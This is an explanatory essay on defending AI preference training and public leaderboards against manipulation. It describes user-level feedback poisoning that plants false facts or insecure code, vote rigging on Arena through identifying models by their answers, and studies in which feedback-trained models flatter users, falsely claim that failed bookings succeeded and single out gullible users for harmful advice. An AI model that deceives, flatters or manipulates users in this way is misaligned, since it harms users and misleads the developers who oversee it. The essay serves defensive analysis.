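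The definition of a reliable rater can contain the same mistake. Steinhardt and colleagues require reliable raters to rank items roughly as the manager does, and remark that otherwise "it is not clear that they should even be called reliable". That requirement is reasonable for grading translations, but it would be a mistake for judging whether a disputed law is fair, because raters' honesty would be measured by their agreement with the manager's opinion.

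Minorities can also be right about facts that the majority has missed, and ratings from a few experts can look very similar to ratings from a few bribed raters. *Multicategory Crowdsourcing Accounting for Plurality in Worker Skill and Intention, Task Difficulty* (2013) presents ways to find a few highly skilled workers in a mostly unskilled crowd, to avoid what it calls the "tyranny of the masses". It also warns that a group submitting the same wrong answer could badly damage methods that lack known answers to check against.

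Ignoring the problem also favours some people's preferences over others'. If a developer pools ratings from an unrepresentative group of contractors, the trained model "optimizes an implicit aggregation rule, not society's preferences", according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026). A simple majority vote can shut out the townspeople's views even if nobody chose to exclude them.

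Before discounting a group's ratings, the programme should check whether its members held the same view before the campaign. If raters from those towns already favoured filters in the anchor ratings, the manufacturer's new campaign did not create their preference. A group that formed only after the advertisements began deserves more suspicion, though the caveats about sudden shifts in the anchor ratings also apply here.

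The most informative check is to recruit new people from the same background by a different route and give them the same pairs. If the original group chose filters 80% of the time and the new group chooses them 78% of the time, the view is probably common in those towns. If the new group chooses filters only 30% of the time, something distinguishes the original group from its neighbours, and the programme should look at the original group's accounts and contacts. This check detects collusion better than persuasion, because a campaign that reached the whole town would influence both groups.

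The programme can also vary the facts, writing one version of a prompt in which a test found lead and another in which it found nothing harmful. People drawing on experience of bad pipes might choose the filter 90% of the time in the first case and 35% in the second, while paid raters might choose it 95% of the time in both. Colluders could pass this check by answering honestly when the facts are clear. Some sincere people distrust official tests and could fail it, so the programme should ask raters who fail about their choices rather than exclude them.

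Whatever method it uses, the programme should record how much weight it takes away from raters in each region, language and age group. If people from the lead-pipe towns are 12% of the pool but 40% of those discounted, the method may be detecting where raters live. The programme should also combine the ratings with and without the group. If the winning answer changes, a person should review the case and write down the reason, and someone from the affected community should be able to challenge it.

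Impostors can exploit rules that give minorities extra protection. MaxMin-RLHF, one of the methods that Kleine Buening and colleagues examined, chooses the behaviour that leaves the worst-served rater as well off as possible. In their example, a rater who honestly reports moderately liking the compromise gets a benefit of 0.5. By pretending that the compromise is worthless to them, the rater makes the method switch to their favourite and gets 0.75. A manufacturer's accounts could likewise pose as a neglected community, so a programme that adopts such a rule needs stronger identity checks for the groups it protects.

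The programme often does not have to choose between the groups. The townspeople and the other raters may both be right about their own homes, in which case the developer can add a third answer in which the model asks whether the house has lead pipes and advises accordingly. If both groups prefer it, the dispute came from the two answers they were originally given. A question about a disputed law may have no such answer. The programme can then keep the two groups' ratings separate and train the model to describe both positions, instead of using a formula to choose which group to believe.

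## Handling votes and feedback from the public

A programme can tell a real minority from a bribed bloc only if it knows who its raters are and can recruit more people like them. It can't do this with people who press a thumbs-up button in a chat product or vote on a comparison site. Anyone can join, and few casual users would put up with the identity checks that paid raters go through. The developer also can't keep users away from advertising or one another, or make them study a guide.

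Public voters' standards also change. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) describes the voters on Arena as "a large and changing public" and argues that people have become more demanding. An anchor item is of little use when different people vote each month.

Members of the public also choose what to rate. When paid raters are assigned comparisons at random, the filter manufacturer's supporters among them get only a small share of the comparisons about water filters. On a chat product, those supporters can ask about filters as often as they like and rate only the answers that help their cause.

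### What one user can plant in a model

*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues at MIT, 2025) tested how much damage an ordinary user could do. It assumed an attacker who can write prompts and click approve or disapprove, but can't write the model's answers or edit the training data. The attacker finds a prompt that makes the model sometimes give a true answer and sometimes a false one, then approves the false ones. If the developer trains on those clicks, the false answer can become more likely in other people's conversations too.

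The main experiments used Zephyr-7B-beta, a small open model, and 2,000 training examples. A tenth of the examples came from the simulated attacker and the rest from a public dataset of ordinary feedback. The table shows how often the model gave the planted answer after training.

| What the attacker planted | Choosing between two options | Answering freely |
|---|---|---|
| An invented animal | 51% or 65%, depending on the attack | No lasting effect |
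| False financial news | 81% | No lasting effect |
| An insecure coding habit | 53% | 60% |

Before the attack, the model chose the false claim about the animal 5% of the time and the false news 34% of the time. After the attack, its score on a short test of general knowledge had barely changed, so a developer who checked only that score would not have noticed the attack.

The researchers also wrote the poisoned examples directly into the training data, as a dishonest employee could. The model then chose the falsehood in 97% of two-option questions and stated it in 93% of its free answers. When attackers had only user-level access, the planted facts did not appear in free answers even with 40% of 5,000 examples poisoned. In a preliminary run with 5,000 poisoned examples out of 10,000, they appeared 16% of the time.

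Hillel and colleagues suggest that insecure code was easier to plant than the invented animal because the attack only strengthened something the model already did, whereas the animal contradicted what it had learned. A filter manufacturer's aim is closer to the coding case, because models already recommend filters in some answers and the manufacturer only needs them to do so more often.

The number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share. With 100 poisoned examples among 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the false news 73% of the time, so a developer can't count on feedback from honest users to cancel out an attacker's influence. The training method also made a large difference. Most of the experiments used KTO, which learns from single approvals and disapprovals. With DPO, the researchers report an effect of 11% on two-option questions and 5% on free answers. They call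 this comparable to KTO, but it is far below the 51% and 65% reported for KTO.

It is unknown whether large developers' filters would stop such an attack. Hillel and colleagues alerted the main providers but could not test their safeguards. A filter that looked for many approvals of similar, oddly worded prompts would probably catch the crudest version. But an attacker can vary the wording, and in these experiments a mixture of wordings worked at least as well as a single one.

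In earlier work on code assistants, Sun, Du and colleagues (*FDI*, 2024) built a code-completion system that kept learning from its users, then used the feedback channel to make it suggest vulnerable code, advertisements and malicious libraries. They found existing defences ineffective. They also point out that an attacker can work out which filters a system uses by submitting several kinds of feedback and checking which ones had an effect after the next update.

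### How user approval made ChatGPT flatter people

The best-documented failure of public feedback involved no attacker. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The company believes this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". Because users sometimes favour agreeable answers, their clicks probably amplified the sycophancy.

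OpenAI blames the clicks only in part. The same update also changed how the model used memory and more recent data, and each change had looked beneficial by itself. The company called this an early assessment and gave no figures for how much each change contributed.

OpenAI's automatic tests of the update generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-launch test for sycophancy and released the update because of the users' response. The user trial was a poor check on the new reward signal because both measured whether users approved of the answers. An expert audit would have assessed whether the answers deserved approval.

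OpenAI changed the model's instructions late on the Sunday and started a full rollback on the Monday, which took about a day. It promised to add tests for sycophancy, to let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when user trials look good, and to try some updates on volunteers first. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it had also admitted relying too much on short-term feedback and said it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. Outsiders can't tell from either statement how much influence the clicks have had since.

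### Singling out susceptible users

OpenAI noticed the flattery within days because it reached everybody. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) show how the same incentive can do harm that hardly anyone sees. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small, safety-trained model, to win the approval of simulated users who wanted to talk about personal problems, book a ticket, get advice on a risky choice or discuss politics. Within a few rounds, the model was telling users that failed bookings had succeeded and encouraging those who wanted to steal or take drugs.

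In those runs, every simulated user rewarded bad behaviour. The researchers then changed the counselling setting so that only 2% of users would approve of harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise these users from what they revealed about themselves, and it encouraged their plans while giving everyone else sensible advice. It scored the same on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity as it had before training.

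The remedies had limited success. Mixing safety examples into the training data did little to reduce the harm, even when they made up 75% of the data, though it did improve the model's scores on safety tests. Using a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data helped in some settings. In the booking task, the model stopped lying but learned to talk users out of booking, which is harder to detect.

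Language models played all the users in the experiment, and the profiles of the susceptible ones included hints that they were gullible. Williams and colleagues report that the effect persisted without those hints, but susceptible people may be harder to identify in real life. Even so, the experiment is a good reason to distrust average approval, which can be high while a few people get dangerous advice. Paid raters have some protection because a model usually has no information about the person who will rate its answer. Without that information, it can still learn tricks that work on most raters, but it can't tailor them to an individual.

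### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

Users can also pressure a developer without using the feedback buttons. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users protested, some describing the model as a friend or partner, and OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers within days. It retired the model from ChatGPT in February 2026 despite further protests.

Appeals to save GPT-4o that read as if a chatbot wrote them are weak evidence for some commentators' claim that the model encouraged its users to campaign for it. Someone who already wants to save a model may well ask it for help with the wording, and a model trained to please will probably agree. To show that the model started the campaigning, an investigator would need conversations in which it raised the subject first, and would also have to check whether other models do the same with equally attached users.

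A developer can take the protest seriously without treating it as rating data. People who lose a service they rely on have a real complaint. But the protesters selected themselves, and their attachment to the service does not show that the model's answers were good.

### Rigging a public ranking

Votes on a comparison site can affect a model's training as well as its reputation. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* describes an April 2026 policy under which the site shares conversation data with developers whose unreleased models it tests, to help them improve those models. Some people also bet on the site's rankings. Struct's *Will Mistral AI have the top AI model on December 31* lists a betting market with a trading volume of $447,000, settled by the site's ranking at the end of 2025.

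Arena hides the models' names until after the vote, so someone who wants to promote a model must first recognise its answers. In *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025), researchers did this with about 95% accuracy using little more than counts of the words in each answer. They then simulated an attacker on a copy of the ranking built from about 1.7 million past votes. The attacker voted for the chosen model whenever it seemed to appear and skipped the other comparisons.

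| Change in rank | Rigged votes | Prompts submitted |
|---|---|---|
| 2nd to 1st | 696 | 45,000 |
| 5th to 1st | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| 129th to 125th | 381 | 24,000 |

The attacker needs far more prompts than votes because any one model seldom comes up. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to avoid this problem. The Bradley–Terry formula links all the models' scores, so a vote between two other models can also help the target, for example by lowering a close rival's score. With 20,000 new votes, an attacker who used every comparison raised a model by about ten places on average, compared with four for an attacker who waited for the target to appear.

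An attacker may be able to raise a model's ranking without casting dishonest votes. Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *Leaderboard Hacking*, used a dataset of about 100,000 votes and 55 models to simulate voters who voted honestly but chose prompts that favored a target model. Adding comparisons in Hungarian moved one model that did well in that language from 33rd place to 18th. Some models rose after as few as 500 added prompts. When the researchers also entered copies of models that the target usually beat, the largest gain was 45 places.

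The filter manufacturer's supporters could do something similar on a chat product. They could ask thousands of questions about homes with lead in the water, where a filter is good advice, and approve the answers that recommend one. Each rating would be honest and correct, but a reward model trained on these ratings might also give high scores to answers that recommend filters for homes that don't need them.

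Rankings with more votes are harder to rig, but only in proportion to the number of votes. Fleisig and colleagues found that raising a model two or three places often took fewer than 2,000 votes in their dataset. If the proportion held on Arena's main text ranking, which has more than five million votes, the same rise could take up to about 100,000.

### Defences for open voting

Logins, limits on each account and tests for bots all make an attack more expensive. Without defences, the attack in the table would cost about $440, nearly all of it for training a detector, the software that recognises the model. The researchers also suggest ignoring repeated prompts, which would force the attacker to train a new detector for each prompt at about $2.20. Moving from fifth place to first takes 206,000 prompts, which would then cost about $450,000. But Min and colleagues trained a detector that also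 worked on new prompts, identifying 161 of 180 answers they collected from the real site. Ignoring repeated prompts may therefore add much less to the attacker's cost.

**Looking for unusual voters.** A site can compare each person's votes with those of ordinary users. This catches attackers who vote at random when the model they are promoting is absent, but not those who vote according to the public ranking. In one of Min and colleagues' tests, an attacker who voted normally about a fifth of the time cut the detection rate to 20% and lost less than 15% of the gain in rank. A site could publish a slightly altered ranking to catch people who copy it, but honest readers would then see a less accurate ranking.

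**Discarding surprising votes.** Min and colleagues tried removing votes that contradicted a model's past record. Their best attacks still gained six or seven places under the strictest setting, compared with about ten without the rule. The rule also discards honest votes for a weaker model that happened to give the better answer.

Fleisig and colleagues changed the formula to give wins by low-ranked models less weight. The largest gain from entering copies fell from 15 places to eight, but the average gain rose slightly, from 2.74 to 2.81. To counter carefully chosen prompts, they suggest grouping prompts by subject or language and weighting each group equally. That should limit the effect of many questions in Hungarian or about lead, provided the site picks categories that the attacker has not anticipated.

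**Publishing how much rigging a result can survive.** Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Certified Corruption Budgets*, calculate how many forged votes it would take to undermine a claim that one model beats another. If a model wins a share ½ + δ of its comparisons, each new vote adds close to 2δ to the number of forged votes needed. A model that wins 60% of the time can thus withstand about 200 more forged votes for every 1,000 new votes. On real Arena votes, clearly separated models could withstand about 2,000 forged votes. Close contests are much more fragile. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model* (2025) reports that removing 0.003% of votes can change which models rank highest. These calculations treat votes from people persuaded by a campaign as genuine, so they don't measure how well a result withstands persuasion.

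When the first of these studies came out in January 2025, the site already had bot protection, usage limits and a way to detect malicious users, and its operators were adding logins. They knew of no attempts to rig the ranking, though an attacker who imitated ordinary voters would have been hard to detect.

As of 2026, Arena's *FAQ* says people may vote as often as they like, but only votes cast while the models are anonymous count. Arena's policy requires at least 1,000 votes before a model joins the ranking. Arena has published its ranking code and releases part of its data, so outsiders can audit the results. Neither the FAQ nor the policy explains how the site finds rigged votes. Some secrecy is sensible, but it leaves outsiders unable to judge whether unlimited voting per person is safe.

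Developers can also win votes by tuning a model to voters' tastes. Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident* describes an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 that reached second place with expressive answers full of emojis. The public version lacked that style. Arena now requires developers who want an early listing to confirm in writing that they will release the same model that was tested.

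### Requiring agreement across viewpoints

Community Notes, the fact-checking system on the social network X, handles an open public differently. Volunteers write notes that add context to posts, and other volunteers rate how helpful the notes are. A note appears to everyone only if people who usually disagree with each other both find it helpful. This is known as a bridging algorithm. In simplified form, it predicts each rating as:

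rating = overall average + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

The algorithm estimates every term from the ratings themselves, without asking anyone about their politics. When a note's support comes mainly from one side, the last term accounts for that support, so the algorithm gives the note little credit for helpfulness.

Suppose 80% of raters are on one side of a dispute. Note 1 pleases 90% of that side and 10% of the other, while Note 2 pleases 70% and 65%. Note 1 wins a simple vote by 74% to 69%. A bridging algorithm gives the two sides roughly equal weight whatever their size, so Note 1 scores about 50% and Note 2 about 67%.

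An interested party therefore gains little by adding supporters to the larger side. It does better with accounts that first build a record of agreeing with the smaller side. If that side has 100 genuine raters and the party adds 50 such accounts to support Note 1, support there rises from 10% to 40%, which raises the note's score to 65%. If the same accounts also reject Note 2, that note's score falls to about 57% and Note 1 wins. A small group of accounts on the smaller side can suppress a good note as well as promote a bad one. X publishes the algorithm and the ratings, which helps outside auditors but also lets an attacker test an attack in advance.

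Bridging needs many people to rate the same item, but usually only one user sees a given chatbot answer. A developer could still use it for a fixed set of comparisons about a disputed law, where the two sides are easy to find. It would be less useful against the filter manufacturer, because an advertising campaign that reaches people of all political views produces what looks like broad agreement. It could also give low ratings to advice that residents of the towns with lead pipes need, because the other side of the dispute has no reason to support it.

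### Deciding what public feedback may change

A developer has four main options, and can choose differently for each subject.

**The company can keep the feedback out of training.** This is the safest choice for factual claims, code and every topic in the threat assessment. Staff can still read complaints to find faults, since OpenAI notes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But the feedback has to be kept out of release decisions too. If the company uses approval rates to choose which version of a model to release, it is still selecting for approval, only more slowly.

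**The developer can cap each account's weight.** In Hillel and colleagues' main experiments, the simulated attacker supplied 200 of the 2,000 training examples. If the developer counted at most five ratings per account on any one subject, an attacker would need 40 accounts to supply 200. Those would cost $2,800 at the $70 that one seller asked for a rater's account, but accounts on a free chat product would cost far less. The cap works better if the developer counts only accounts with several months of varied use. It does little against a political movement with thousands of real members.

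**The developer can delay using the feedback.** Holding ratings for two months gives staff time to look for sudden bursts of approval on one topic. An attacker also takes longer to learn which feedback gets through. During the delay, the developer can ask some users again, since a person who approved of advice to buy a water filter may have found out that the tap water was fine. A patient attacker can wait out the delay. Complaints about dangerous answers should go to staff at once, even if training waits.

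**The developer can have a vetted panel check the public's feedback.** Panel members judge a sample of the rated answers without seeing the public's ratings, which could influence them. Suppose the panel agrees with 85% of public approvals on ordinary subjects but only 55% on water filters. If it checked 400 approvals in each group, the margin of error for each percentage is at most about five points, so the developer has good reason to set aside the public's ratings on filters. The panel also needs prompts drawn at random from all users' conversations. If it sees only what people chose to rate, a flood of questions about lead will still shape what the model learns.

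For most developers, it makes sense to let the public report problems and have the panel supply the ratings used in training. Training directly on clicks, with a cap and a delay, is easier to defend for small matters such as table layout. Ratings of tone should also come from the panel, because the April 2025 update showed how easily a preference for warmth turns into flattery.
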